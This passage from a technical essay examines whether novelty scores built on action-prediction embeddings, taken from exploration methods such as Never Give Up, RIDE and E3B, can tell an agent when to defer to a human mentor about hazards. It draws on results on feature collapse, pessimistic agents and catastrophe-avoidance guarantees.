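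Random driving produces some evidence that careful driving lacks. A careful driver who spots the wrong-way car in time never hits it, so the recordings contain no impact that changes the motion of the driver's own car. In a simulator, a random driver would sometimes crash into it, and encoding the other car would then help predict actions, at least just before the collision. The injured person on the shoulder never affects the car's motion, so the only trace of them in the data comes from drivers who stop for them. Random driving removes that trace because its actions don't depend on whether anyone is there.

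## Measuring novelty in an action-prediction embedding

The best-known formulas for computing a novelty score from an action-prediction embedding come from research on exploration, where the score serves as a reward.

### A hundred noisy features

Suppose an observation consists of 102 numbers. Two are the agent's lane position and speed, which it controls. The other 100 are independent noise drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1).

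Two observations with the same lane position and speed differ only in their 100 noise features. The difference between two standard normal numbers has a variance of 2, so each noise feature adds 2 to the squared distance on average, and all 100 add 200. Each squared difference has a variance of 8, so the squared distance has a standard deviation of √800, or about 28.

If the lane position shifts by 5, the squared distance grows by 25, which is less than one standard deviation. About 95% of ordinary pairs fall below a threshold of 249, and the shifted observation would exceed it only about 20% of the time. Searching a large memory for the closest match makes the shift easier to detect, because the closest of many stored observations differs less by chance. But the scatter in squared distance grows with the number of noise features, and a camera image can have thousands.

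An embedding that contains only the two controllable features removes the noise. The squared distance is then 0 without the shift and 25 with it, so the shift is easy to detect. But suppose one of the other 100 features is the sideways position of a car beyond the barrier, and a shift of 5 in that feature puts the car on the agent's side of the road. The embedding omits this feature, so the shift adds 0 to the squared distance.

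| What changes | Average squared distance over all 102 features | Squared distance in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Only the noise | 200 | 0 |
| The agent's lane position, by 5 | 225 | 25 |
| The other car's position, by 5 | 225 | 0 |

The choice of formula therefore matters only for the features that the encoder keeps.

### Three formulas

The oldest kind of exploration bonus is based on visit counts. For example, an agent might receive 1/√n on its nth visit to a state. This doesn't help if no state repeats exactly. *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (Henaff, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot whose camera picks up trees outside the window, a clock and a television, so that every image is unique and n is always 1.

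Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, estimate the count from nearby embeddings instead. The agent's memory is empty at the start of each episode, which is one attempt at a game. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It computes the embedding of the current observation.
2. It finds the k closest embeddings in its memory (ten in the main experiments) and measures the squared distance d² to each.
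3. It divides each d² by d_m², a running average of such squared distances, then subtracts 0.008 and replaces any negative result with zero.
4. It converts each result into a similarity K between 0 and 1.
5. It computes the reward from the sum of the similarities and stores the new embedding.

Leaving out the small subtraction, the formulas are:

K = ε / (d²/d_m² + ε)

r = 1 / (√ΣK + c)

Here ε and c are small constants, unrelated to the deferral threshold ε and the hazard bit c. The sum of the similarities stands in for the visit count. If both constants are 0.001 and all ten neighbours match the current embedding, each K is 1 and the reward is about 0.32. If all ten are at the average distance, each K is about 0.001 and the reward is about 9.9.

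Never Give Up also multiplies this reward by a factor between 1 and 5 that reflects novelty over the agent's whole lifetime. The factor comes from random network distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed random network and makes larger errors on unfamiliar images. Because the factor depends on the image, it could reflect a car that the embedding omits. But if the embedding matches ten stored ones, even the maximum factor raises the reward only from 0.32 to about 1.6, far below the 9.9 for an ordinary new position.

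Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, reward the agent for changing its embedding from one step to the next:

r = ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ / √N(x′)

N(x′) is the number of times the agent has visited the new state in the current episode. Dividing the reward by its square root halves the reward on the fourth visit, so the agent gains little by going back and forth between the same states. The reward signal never trains the encoder, because otherwise the agent could increase its reward just by spreading its embeddings apart.

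This score is much higher for actions that change the surroundings. In a maze of rooms, opening a door earned an average of 0.0490, moving forward 0.0181 and turning 0.0071. The forward-prediction error of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module gave all three actions between 0.0052 and 0.0056.

Henaff and colleagues' method, E3B, measures how unusual an embedding is compared with the spread of earlier ones:

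b = φᵀ C⁻¹ φ, where C = λI + the sum of φᵢφᵢᵀ over earlier steps

The matrix C records how widely the embeddings have varied in each direction during the episode. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant, 0.1 in most of the experiments, that makes C invertible. In suitable coordinates, the formula becomes a simple sum:

b = Σ zᵢ² / mᵢ

Here zᵢ is the new embedding's coordinate in direction i, and mᵢ is λ plus the sum of the squares of all earlier coordinates in that direction. A large coordinate therefore adds much more to the bonus in a direction where the embedding has stayed near zero than in one where it has often varied. If every place had its own direction, the bonus after n earlier visits would be 1/(n + λ). With λ = 0.1, the bonus would be 10 on the first visit, 0.91 on the second and 0.32 on the fourth.

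Inverting C at every step would be slow for embeddings of 256 to 1,024 numbers, so E3B updates the inverse directly. It computes u = C⁻¹φ and subtracts uuᵀ/(1 + b) from C⁻¹. This made the calculation about three times as fast.

### Tests with distractors

To test Never Give Up, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built the Random Disco Maze, a 21 by 21 grid in which each piece of wall randomly takes one of five colours at every step. Even 20 pieces of wall could be coloured in about 95 trillion ways, so the agent practically never sees the same image twice. The agent's only reward was for novelty, and stepping into a wall ended the episode.

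With the action-prediction embedding, the agent learned to follow each branch of the maze as far as it could before turning back, sometimes retracing dozens of steps. With an untrained encoder, or with random network distillation alone, it learned to avoid the walls but didn't explore. Stepping back and forth between two squares was enough to earn a novelty reward, because the changing colours made every step look new.

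The method also worked in harder games such as *Pitfall!*, where it reached a mean score of 8,400 and explored an average of 46 rooms per episode. According to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, no earlier algorithm had scored above zero in that game without human demonstrations or hand-made features.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested a version of the noisy television in which a ball changed to a random colour whenever the agent took a particular action. The ball attracted the agent trained with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and lowered its performance, and an agent that counted visits took longer to learn. The researchers report that RIDE was robust, which they attribute to its embedding having no incentive to encode features the agent can't influence. That explanation doesn't quite fit, since a colour change helps to predict the action, as the channel did in the earlier television test.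 RIDE and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module both learn their embeddings from forward and inverse models, so the difference more likely comes from the reward formula. A new colour may shift the embedding less than an open door does, and RIDE's visit count reduces the reward for repeats.

Henaff and colleagues tested their method on 16 tasks from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon games whose observations include a map, text messages and a list of statistics. The distractor was a time counter in the statistics, which makes nearly every observation unique. NovelD, an earlier method that gives a bonus only for the first visit to a state in each episode, failed on all but two of the tasks.

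NovelD did better when the researchers chose what it counted, but the right choice depended on the task. Counting the agent's positions worked very well on the nine navigation tasks and failed on all seven tasks that required skills such as using a wand. Counting messages had roughly the opposite result. E3B received the full observation and performed best overall. It did significantly worse with a random encoder or the policy's own encoder, which suggests that action prediction had reduced the influence of the counter and other irrelevant details.

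E3B also had a distractor problem. With all 78 of the game's actions available, the agent failed the skill tasks and spent its time on actions such as trying to pay a shopkeeper who wasn't there, which produced a new message but changed nothing else. Henaff and colleagues suspect that the embedding kept the messages because they reveal which action the agent took. The researchers restricted the agent to useful actions and left the problem for future work.

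Distractors that the agent triggers are still a standard test. *CIG* (2026) overwrites part of the image with random content that refreshes when the agent takes a designated action. Scores based on similarity to stored observations have another weakness. Hou and colleagues point out that they tend to reward random states early on, when the memory holds too few examples to show that the randomness is ordinary. A deferring agent with a short record would likewise call its mentor about harmless randomness.

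Researchers still use these scores. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses E3B with an action-prediction encoder and finds that its bonus roughly counts the agent's positions in simple navigation tasks. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) applies similar formulas to a small language model learning mathematics, but measures novelty on the model's hidden states, the numbers inside the network, instead of an action-prediction embedding. The average result on five tests was 45.6 without a novelty bonus, 47.4 with a nearest-neighbour score, 48.1 with an elliptical score and 48.9 with random network distillation. Training four times as long without a bonus gave 47.3, almost the same as using the nearest-neighbour score.

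### Features that barely move the score

A feature can be present in an embedding and still have almost no effect on its novelty score. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found a likely case in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player collects keys and opens doors across many rooms. They trained linear readouts on the embedding without changing the encoder. The readouts predicted the player's position to within about 12 units, less than 10% of the range. Their room predictions were wrong slightly more than 20% of the time, compared with 96% for guessing, even though predicting the action doesn't require knowing the room.

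To finish a level, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on easier ones. The researchers let the agent's memory last for three episodes, so that repeating an earlier choice would earn a smaller reward. With a hand-made state description that included the number of keys, the agent tried a different combination of keys and doors each time, and its game score rose from about 14,700 in the first episode to about 34,000 in the third. With the learned embedding, it didn't vary its choices like this. The researchers presume that the signal for the keys was too weak for the novelty score to distinguish the situations. The agent controls how many keys it holds, so weak encoding can affect even controllable features.

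The elliptical score can amplify a weak signal. Suppose an embedding has two controllable features that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a third coordinate that has always been 0 until a hazard shifts it by 0.1. The shift adds 0.01 to squared Euclidean distances that average 4. After 1,000 observations, a typical observation has an elliptical score of about 0.002. With a regularization constant of 0.1, the hazard's coordinate adds 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 to the score, which is fifty times as much.

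This works only if the coordinate barely varied before. If its standard deviation had been 0.1, the same shift would add only about 0.001. Harmless changes in directions that barely varied before would also set off the alarm, and an embedding with hundreds of coordinates may have many such directions.

### From exploration bonus to deferral trigger

An explorer that misses something new loses a chance to learn, but it usually gets more. Never Give Up, for example, trained on 35 billion frames of each game. Even death does a curious agent little harm. Burda and colleagues treated it as just another transition, which returned the agent to the familiar start of the game. But a deferring agent that misses a new hazard may have an accident the first time it meets it. If an accident is 10,000 times as bad as a call to the mentor, and the mentor would prevent it, the agent should call whenever the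 risk of an accident from carrying on exceeds 1 in 10,000.

The two uses also differ in what the score should ignore. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues explain their choice of embedding with the example of an agent in a busy city. The agent would earn novelty rewards for standing still while pedestrians and vehicles pass, so a score used for exploration should ignore them. But a score used to decide whether a car needs help must respond to a pedestrian stepping into the road.

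An exploring agent approaches whatever scores high on novelty, while a deferring agent should stop. In *Pitfall!*, a simpler version of Never Give Up averaged 15,200 points without random network distillation and 9,400 with it, though the results varied widely between runs. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that agents trained with random network distillation tend to keep interacting with dangerous objects instead of exploring further.

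Several details that help exploration would be faults in an alarm. Never Give Up and E3B empty their memories at the start of every episode, and Henaff and colleagues found that E3B explored significantly worse without this reset. But a car that cleared its memory before each trip would ask its mentor for help even in familiar places, such as its own driveway. A deferring agent needs a permanent record of only those situations in which it can predict what the mentor would do. If it stored every situation it encountered, one undetected hazard would make the next one look familiar.

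A fixed threshold also needs a score whose scale stays the same. In a direction where the embedding varies with a standard deviation of 1, a deviation of 5 has an elliptical score of about 0.25 after 100 observations but only 0.0025 after 10,000, so a threshold of 0.1 would no longer catch it. The closely related Mahalanobis distance avoids this problem by dividing the sum in C by the number of observations. The running average in Never Give Up can also change the scale of the score. If a car drove into a region where every embedding was far from every other, the average would rise and the scores would fall back towards normal.

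RIDE's score has a different problem because it compares only consecutive observations. Suppose a car drifts sideways by 5 units over five seconds and records ten images a second. Each image differs from the last by only 0.1, although the final one is 5 units from anything in training. A hazard already in view when the car starts produces no change. Raileanu and Rocktäschel suggest that future methods could distinguish desirable from undesirable changes to help the agent act safely, but their score rewards both.

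The experiments in *Never Give Up*, *RIDE* and *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* measure game scores, rooms visited and area explored. None of them counts how many unfamiliar hazards a novelty threshold catches when a trained agent encounters them. Other researchers may have run that test, but success at exploration doesn't show that such a threshold would catch hazards.

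## The argument that these embeddings hide uncontrollable hazards

Without a count of how many hazards a novelty threshold catches, the worry about action-prediction embeddings rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The encoder gives the same embedding to observations that differ only in whether a hazard is present.
2. The novelty score depends only on the embedding.
3. Nothing else alerts the agent.
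4. The agent should defer when the hazard is present.

If all four premises hold, the agent carries on when it should have asked for help. The first and fourth are the most open to doubt.

### Equal alarm rates

Let Z be the embedding and g any function that turns it into a novelty score. Suppose that Z has the same distribution whether or not the hazard is present. The values of Z that push the score above the threshold ε are then equally likely in both cases:

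P(g(Z) > ε | hazard) = P(g(Z) > ε | no hazard)

The left side is the detection rate and the right side is the false-alarm rate. They are equal at every threshold and for every g, so a better distance formula wouldn't help. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the agent detects 1% of hazards, which is no better than chance.

More images don't help either. At ten images a second, a camera takes about 70 in the seven seconds before the wrong-way car arrives. If each image had an independent 1% chance of setting off the alarm, the chance of at least one alarm would be about 50%, but it would be the same in any seven seconds of ordinary driving.

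The result still holds approximately if the two distributions are nearly the same. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of embeddings. The detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most δ. With δ = 0.05 and a 1% false-alarm rate, the agent catches at most 6% of hazards.

The first premise doesn't guarantee equal distributions, because a hazard may tend to occur in particular surroundings. If wrong-way cars mostly appeared at night and the embedding encoded darkness, the alarm rate could differ even though the embedding omitted the cars.

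Something similar happened in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the far right in training but could be anywhere in testing. Trinh and colleagues trained a separate network on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask for help. When this network received the raw image, it requested help 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never with it absent. When it received only the agent's internal features, it requested help 6.1% of the time with the coin and 13.4% without. The network given these features had learned to request help near ledges, where many of the coins were, which greatly improved the agent's performance.

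A designer normally can't train on future hazards. The triggers that used no test data did no better than asking at random. Those based on the agent's action probabilities did clearly worse, and those based on unusual observations did about the same. The agent had learned its features from reward rather than from predicting actions, but the equality above applies to any embedding.

### Variation that the encoder has seen

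The first premise is most secure for features that varied throughout training without helping to predict an action, such as the traffic beyond the barrier. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove a general result of this kind for networks that learn without human labels. Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing inputs unlike the training data. In their model, an input x has two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and the training task depends only on x₁. The encoder minimizes:

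L = I(x; z) − β · I(z; y)

Here z is the embedding and y is the correct answer to the training task. The first term counts the bits that z contains about the input. The second rewards bits that help with the task, and β sets the trade-off. Adding a bit about x₂ raises the first term by one and leaves the second unchanged, so the best embedding contains nothing about x₂. A detector that uses only this embedding can't recognize new values of x₂, a failure that Yang and colleagues call label blindness.

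Action prediction fits this model if x₁ is the endogenous state, x₂ is the exogenous state and the data come from an exogenous-free policy. But the theorem also assumes that training compresses the embedding, which action prediction alone doesn't ensure.

A detector would still be unreliable if the embedding kept only a little information about the hazard. Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality, which gives a minimum error rate for any prediction from limited information. If a hazard is present half the time and the embedding contains 0.1 bits of information about it, any detector using that embedding will be wrong at least 32% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

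The paper extends the theorem to training data that omit some values of x₂, and concludes that the embedding contains no information about x₂ there either. This step seems to need a further assumption. The loss is an average over the training data, so an encoder could ignore x₂ on all the training data and still respond strongly to a value missing from it.

Yang and colleagues' account of the benchmarks fits this reading. Methods that don't use labels can do well on common tests, where the unfamiliar images come from a different dataset and differ from the familiar ones in many ways. They therefore propose a harder test, called adjacent detection, which randomly divides the labels of a single dataset into familiar and unfamiliar. In one example, the detector had to recognize unfamiliar facial expressions. The network's features barely responded to the eyebrows and mouth, and detection failed.

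The wrong-way car resembles the adjacent test because it looks like any other car, and only its position and direction are unusual. Sun and colleagues' results with foreign photographs, described earlier, are therefore probably too optimistic for such hazards. A light aircraft landing on the freeway would be closer to their test.

### Objects that the encoder has never seen

A simple encoder illustrates why the response to a new object can go either way. Suppose the embedding is a single number:

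z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The input x₁ helps predict actions, x₂ varies but doesn't help, and x₃ is always 0 in training. If the loss penalizes useless variation, training pushes w₂ towards 0. The weight w₃ only multiplies 0, so it doesn't affect the loss and keeps its random starting value.

A new object now sets x₃ to 5. If w₃ started at 0.3, the embedding moves by 1.5, which might well exceed the threshold. If w₃ started at 0.01, the embedding moves by 0.05. Many designers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. At 0.01% per step, a starting value of 0.3 would shrink to about 0.002 after 50,000 steps, and the object would then move the embedding by about 0.01.

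Real objects are rarely this new. Most image encoders apply the same weights across the image, so a car in an unusual place activates the same edge and colour detectors as a car in a usual one. Training on familiar cars therefore affects how the encoder responds to the wrong-way car.

Feature collapse occurs when an encoder maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes it in systems that combine an encoder with a Gaussian process, a model that is confident about inputs similar to its training data. When features collapse, the Gaussian process is confident about the unfamiliar inputs too. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) attributes the collapse to networks discarding much of their input because the training task doesn't need it. The paper concludes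 that it is then impossible to detect unfamiliar inputs from high-level features.

Collapse may be worse when all the training data are of one kind. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives the example of a network that classifies diseases from X-rays. Knowing that an image is an X-ray would help the network reject a photograph of a cat, but not distinguish one disease from another. The paper claims to prove that the embedding loses this information under the kind of compression that Yang and colleagues assume. The proof may have the same gap, since a network trained only on X-rays has no examples of anything else.

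*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes the extreme case geometrically. With ten classes, the embeddings shrink to ten points that span only nine directions, so a change of domain leaves no trace in them. The paper's theory predicts no severe collapse on more varied datasets, including ImageNet, which it uses as controls. Footage from one camera on one freeway is closer to the X-rays than to ImageNet. However, both papers concern classifiers, and predicting actions requires finer detail, such as the agent's exact position, than sorting images into ten classes does.

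A designer can test for collapse with sample hazards. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) compares the density of familiar embeddings around familiar inputs with their density around unfamiliar ones. If the two ranges of density don't overlap, none of the unfamiliar inputs has collapsed onto a familiar one. An overlap doesn't prove collapse, because two different points can have the same density. The test covers only the hazards that the designer thought to include.

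The hazard goes unnoticed if its embedding is close to that of any familiar scene, not just the same scene without the hazard. Suppose the encoder learned to represent cars ahead because drivers in the recordings braked for them. It may then also represent the wrong-way car, but as an ordinary car in the lane ahead. If the encoder processes single images, the embedding doesn't show which way the car is moving, and the novelty score stays low even though the embedding represents the car.

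### Hazards that change what actions do

The first premise is weakest for hazards such as ice, which a good encoder keeps if the training data include icy roads.

Keeping the ice in the embedding creates a different problem. If ice appears often in training, a novelty score that measures the distance to all past observations would stay low on a frozen road. The rule of Plaut and colleagues avoids this by comparing the current situation only with cases in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. If the mentor always slowed down on ice, none of the cases in which the mentor kept up speed involved ice, so the distance is large and the agent asks the mentor.

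When an agent driving a car encounters ice for the first time, the ice counts as an unseen object. A shiny patch 200 metres ahead may or may not change the embedding. Once the car slides, its motion no longer matches its steering, but by then the time when help would have been most useful has passed.

| Hazard | What training determines | Is the first premise true? |
|---|---|---|
| Varied in training but didn't help predict actions | The encoder can ignore it, and tends to if the loss penalizes useless features | Probably |
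| New, but made of familiar parts | The response to the parts, but not to the combination | Often, though it depends on the encoder |
| New and unlike anything in training | Very little | Unpredictable |
| Changed what actions did in training | The encoder has to represent it to predict well | Probably not, unless the effect was rare or weak |

### Other sources of warning

A designer can make the second premise false by computing the score from more than the embedding, and can make the third false by giving the agent a second detector. The third is also false if the mentor is watching. For example, a backup driver who sees the wrong-way car will grab the wheel without being asked.

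*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) points out a weakness of relying on the mentor to intervene. A mentor who is trustworthy when acting alone may still fail to recognize that a sequence of the agent's actions leads to disaster. For example, a surgeon may not realize in time that a robot's unusual series of cuts will harm the patient, even though the surgeon would never make those cuts.

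Some agents also ask for help at random. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) combine a distance threshold with random requests, which the agent uses to learn the mentor's policy. With their settings, ten dimensions and a million steps, the random requests alone occur on about 72% of steps. An agent that asks this often would catch most hazards by chance, but few mentors would tolerate so many requests. The rate of random requests and the protection they give both fall towards zero as the number of steps grows. In the general version of their later algorithm, the agent only learns from the answer to a random request and still takes the action it had already chosen, so the request gives no protection at that step.

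### Why defer about something beyond the agent's control

A hazard can have consequences even if the agent can't influence it, so interrupting someone about it may still be worthwhile.

The agent can still reduce its exposure to the wrong-way car, and a mentor may know whether braking or changing lanes is better. The mentor can also do things the agent can't, such as closing the road, stopping the trains before they reach the cracked bridge, or calling an ambulance for the injured person.

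A system still need not ask about everything unfamiliar. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018), which concerns robot navigation, argues that unfamiliar inputs matter only if they affect the variable relevant to safety. For example, a car need not report an oddly painted aeroplane overhead. This seems right if the designer chooses the variable well. If the variable records only collisions with the robot, the system will treat the bystander's injury as irrelevant, like the aeroplane.

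A simple cost rule covers both sides. Let p be the probability of harm if the agent carries on, and L the size of the loss. Let r be the share of that expected harm that deferring would prevent, and c the cost of a request. Carrying on costs pL on average, while deferring costs c + (1 − r)pL. Deferring is therefore better than carrying on when:

p > c / (rL)

A third option is to act cautiously without asking. Suppose a request costs 1 and prevents 90% of the expected harm, slowing down costs 0.4 and prevents 80%, and an accident costs 20,000. The expected costs are:

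| Probability of harm | Carry on | Slow down alone | Defer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 4.4 | 3 | Defer |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Slow down |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 1.02 | Carry on |

The fourth premise is therefore too strong. A real hazard may call only for slowing down. If the mentor can't help, r is 0 and a request is useless. The wrong-way car may be such a case if the mentor needs several seconds to understand the situation, since the agent has less than seven. The cracked bridge is the opposite case, because nothing the car does on its own reduces the danger to the trains.

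The same rule shows how little a novelty score is worth when its alarm rates are equal. Let h be the fraction of steps on which a hazard is present, L the average loss if the agent then carries on, and f the common alarm rate. The average gain per step from asking whenever the alarm sounds is:

gain = f · (hrL − c)

Because the formula is linear in f, no intermediate threshold is best. The agent should ask at every step if hrL exceeds c, and otherwise never ask. With one hazard in a million steps and the other values as before, each request would reduce the reward by 1 and prevent an average loss of 0.018. Random requests helped in CoinRun partly because Trinh and colleagues didn't subtract a penalty for asking from the reward. They reported performance at each rate of asking because the burden of asking for help relative to the harm differs so much between applications.

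### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

The cost rule requires a probability of harm, which an agent can hardly know for something that has never happened. Cohen and Hutter replace the single estimate with a worst case. Their agent begins with many possible models of the world and updates the probability of each one as it gains experience. At each step, it does the following:

1. It takes the most probable models, in order, until together they have more than a fraction β of the total probability, such as 95%.
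2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case reward across those models.
3. It picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. It defers if the mentor's result beats the worst-case reward by more than a random positive margin, or if every policy has a worst-case reward of zero.

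Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event E that hasn't happened before, unless the mentor chose the action. The probability of this is at least:

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w)

Here w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model of the world. The proof uses a second model, identical to the true one until E happens, after which the reward is zero forever. No experience before E can distinguish the two, so the second model's probability stays at a fixed fraction, c_E, of the true model's. If β is high enough, the second model remains among those the agent considers, and any action that causes E has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent therefore chooses something else or defers. If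 w is 0.01 and c_E is 0.1, a 90% guarantee requires β = 0.9999.

This gives a reason to defer even when no available action helps. An event is a set of histories, each ending with an action, so "drives on in any way with a cracked bridge in view" can be an event. Every driving action would then cause it, so every policy would have a worst-case reward of zero and the agent would defer. Designers don't need to know in advance that cracked bridges are dangerous.

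But "drives on beneath an oddly painted aeroplane" can also be an event, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent would defer to its mentor about that too. The proof that these requests eventually dwindle doesn't bound how many the agent makes before they do. The agent is also intractable unless its class of models is very simple, and its protection against catastrophe is only as good as the mentor.

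All of these results take the agent's observations as given. The agent's models must be able to determine from the history whether E has happened. If a designer ran the agent on embeddings that omit the wrong-way car, the history ending in "drive on" would be the same with or without the car. No event could then distinguish driving towards the car from driving on when it is absent. The agent would have driven on many times in what looked like the same situation, so pessimism about unprecedented events would give it no reason to stop.

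### What the catastrophe guarantees assume

In the 2024 model of Plaut and colleagues, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step. The agent tries to maximize the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

Their first result is that safety is impossible in general without constant help, even if the agent observes everything. For example, suppose each observation is a random number between 0 and 1, and divide this range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of up to 1 in 20,000. Learning which action is safe in one section doesn't help in the others. An agent that takes a million steps but asks its mentor for help far fewer than 10,000 times has to guess in most sections, and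 gets about half of them wrong. Its risk averages about 1 in 80,000 per step, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe over the million steps is about 4 in a million. The mentor knows the safe action in every section, so it always avoids catastrophe.

The problem is solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn, such as policies that switch from one action to another at a single cutoff, and the observations aren't too concentrated. The agent's shortfall compared with the mentor and how often it asks for help then both approach zero. This supports a qualified version of the fourth premise, since an agent can gain safety from a mentor without asking forever.

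The proof also needs local generalization, which an aliased hazard violates. Suppose that on a road with a wrong-way car, braking avoids catastrophe with probability 0.99 and driving on with probability 0.10. On the same road without the car, the mentor drives on. If the agent reuses that answer when the car is there, the loss in safety is 0.89. Local generalization would then require:

0.99 − 0.10 ≤ constant × distance

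If the two situations have the same embedding, the distance is 0 and no constant is large enough. If the encoder separates them by 0.01, the constant must be at least 89, and the bound on the agent's shortfall grows in proportion to the constant.

Plaut and colleagues point out that the agent doesn't need to know which embedding satisfies the assumption. It only needs the distance to the nearest relevant case, which they suggest an out-of-distribution detector could supply. But a detector that uses an aliased embedding gives a distance of 0. In their later paper, they list the need for perfect distances as a limitation and compare it to requiring a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which they describe as a major open problem.

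They also assume that the agent observes the complete state and that the mentor has one fixed action for each state. With an aliased embedding, the mentor would brake in one situation and drive on in another that looks identical to the agent. No policy that uses only the embedding can match both actions, however many times the agent asks the mentor.

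## Tests of whether uncontrollable but relevant features survive

Researchers can test whether action prediction drops a hazard if they know in advance which feature to look for. They have tried this with a falling fruit in a simple video game and a one-bit signal in small synthetic images. In both cases, the agent couldn't control the feature but needed it to choose the right action.

### When an embedding is sufficient

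Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, judge a training objective by whether its embeddings are sufficient for control. They define sufficiency in a weaker and a stricter way:

- **Sufficient for the best policy:** the embedding merges two states only if the best policy acts the same way in both.
- **Sufficient for the action values:** the embedding merges two states only if every action has the same value in both. An action's value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards.

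In the curtain example, an embedding that omits the weather meets the weaker condition but fails the stricter one, because opening the curtain is worth more on a sunny day. The stricter condition guarantees that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values, can find the best policy from the embedding alone.

Both definitions depend on which actions the agent can take. If the reward counts the people on the trains, an embedding that merges the cracked bridge pier with a sound one can support the best policy for a car that can only drive, but not for one that can also defer.

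An objective passes only if every embedding that maximizes it is sufficient. Training on an objective that fails may therefore lose something important, but won't necessarily do so.

### A counterexample with two merged states

Rakelly and colleagues call the action-prediction objective inverse information:

I(A; Z′ | Z) = H(A | Z) − H(A | Z, Z′)

Here Z and Z′ are the embeddings before and after the action A, and H is entropy. The formula gives the number of bits of information about the action that the later embedding adds to the earlier one.

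They prove that inverse information is insufficient with a small example. In each of two states, s₀ and s₁, the agent can choose a₀ or a₁:

| Current state | Result of a₀ | Result of a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | Leads to the reward | No reward |
| s₁ | No reward | Leads to the reward |

The next state is always enough to identify the agent's action, even if s₀ and s₁ share an embedding, so merging them doesn't make action prediction less accurate. But an agent that can't tell them apart has to act the same way in both, so it collects the reward from only one. With the merged embedding, the best achievable return was 0.5, compared with 1.0 for an agent that saw the true state.

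Making the embedding predict the current reward as well would not fix this, because s₀ and s₁ have the same reward and differ only in what comes next. Likewise, the wrong-way car doesn't change the current reward while it is still 400 metres away, because nobody has been hurt yet.

### Catching fruit

The counterexample doesn't depend on whether the agent controls the difference between s₀ and s₁. To test an uncontrollable feature, Rakelly and colleagues used *catcher*, a game in which the player slides a paddle left or right to catch a falling piece of fruit. The episode ends with a positive reward if the player catches the fruit and a negative reward if the player misses it. The player can't change where the fruit falls, so the fruit is exogenous, but its position determines where the paddle should go.

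The researchers collected 50,000 transitions from a player that moved at random and trained encoders on 64-by-64-pixel images. They gave the action-prediction encoder the tightest bottleneck that didn't worsen its predictions, to encourage it to discard information that wasn't needed to predict actions. They then froze each encoder and trained an agent on its embeddings, with five runs per experiment.

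Agents using the action-prediction embedding learned more slowly and ended with lower scores than agents using an embedding trained to predict the future. A separate network trained to recover the fruit's position from the action-prediction embedding made large errors. When the researchers put ten randomly coloured circles behind the game, the performance gap widened. They suggest that such an embedding may represent the background instead of the fruit, so a bottleneck that removes the hazard may not remove distractors.

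In a further experiment, the action-prediction embedding could fail to represent the fruit even when the data came from the best policy, which moves the paddle towards the fruit. This matches the case in the braking example where the images already show the action conclusively, as the paddle's movement does here.

Rakelly and colleagues also trained agents to reproduce the correct action values directly. The average error was roughly the same for sufficient and insufficient embeddings, but agents with insufficient embeddings played worse. The researchers suspect that small errors in a few states changed the agents' actions there. An embedding's failure to represent a rare hazard would likewise be easy to miss if it were judged only by average error.

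### One bit in a corner

The fruit is large, moves smoothly and is always present, so the game doesn't separate controllability from other properties that might affect what an encoder keeps. Pendharkar built a more controlled test with 12 by 12 greyscale images. A 3 by 3 patch in one corner of each image shows a single bit. The rest is a pattern of overlapping waves that shifts in a fixed way at each step, which gives an encoder plenty of predictable structure to learn.

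The agent earns 1 point if its action matches the bit. In the condition relevant here, the action has no effect on the bit. A separate setting fixes the probability that the bit stays the same from one step to the next. At 0.5, the value used for the main results, the bit is a fresh coin flip each time, and at 1.0 it never changes. The reward rule is the same at every setting, so the bit is just as important when it is unpredictable.

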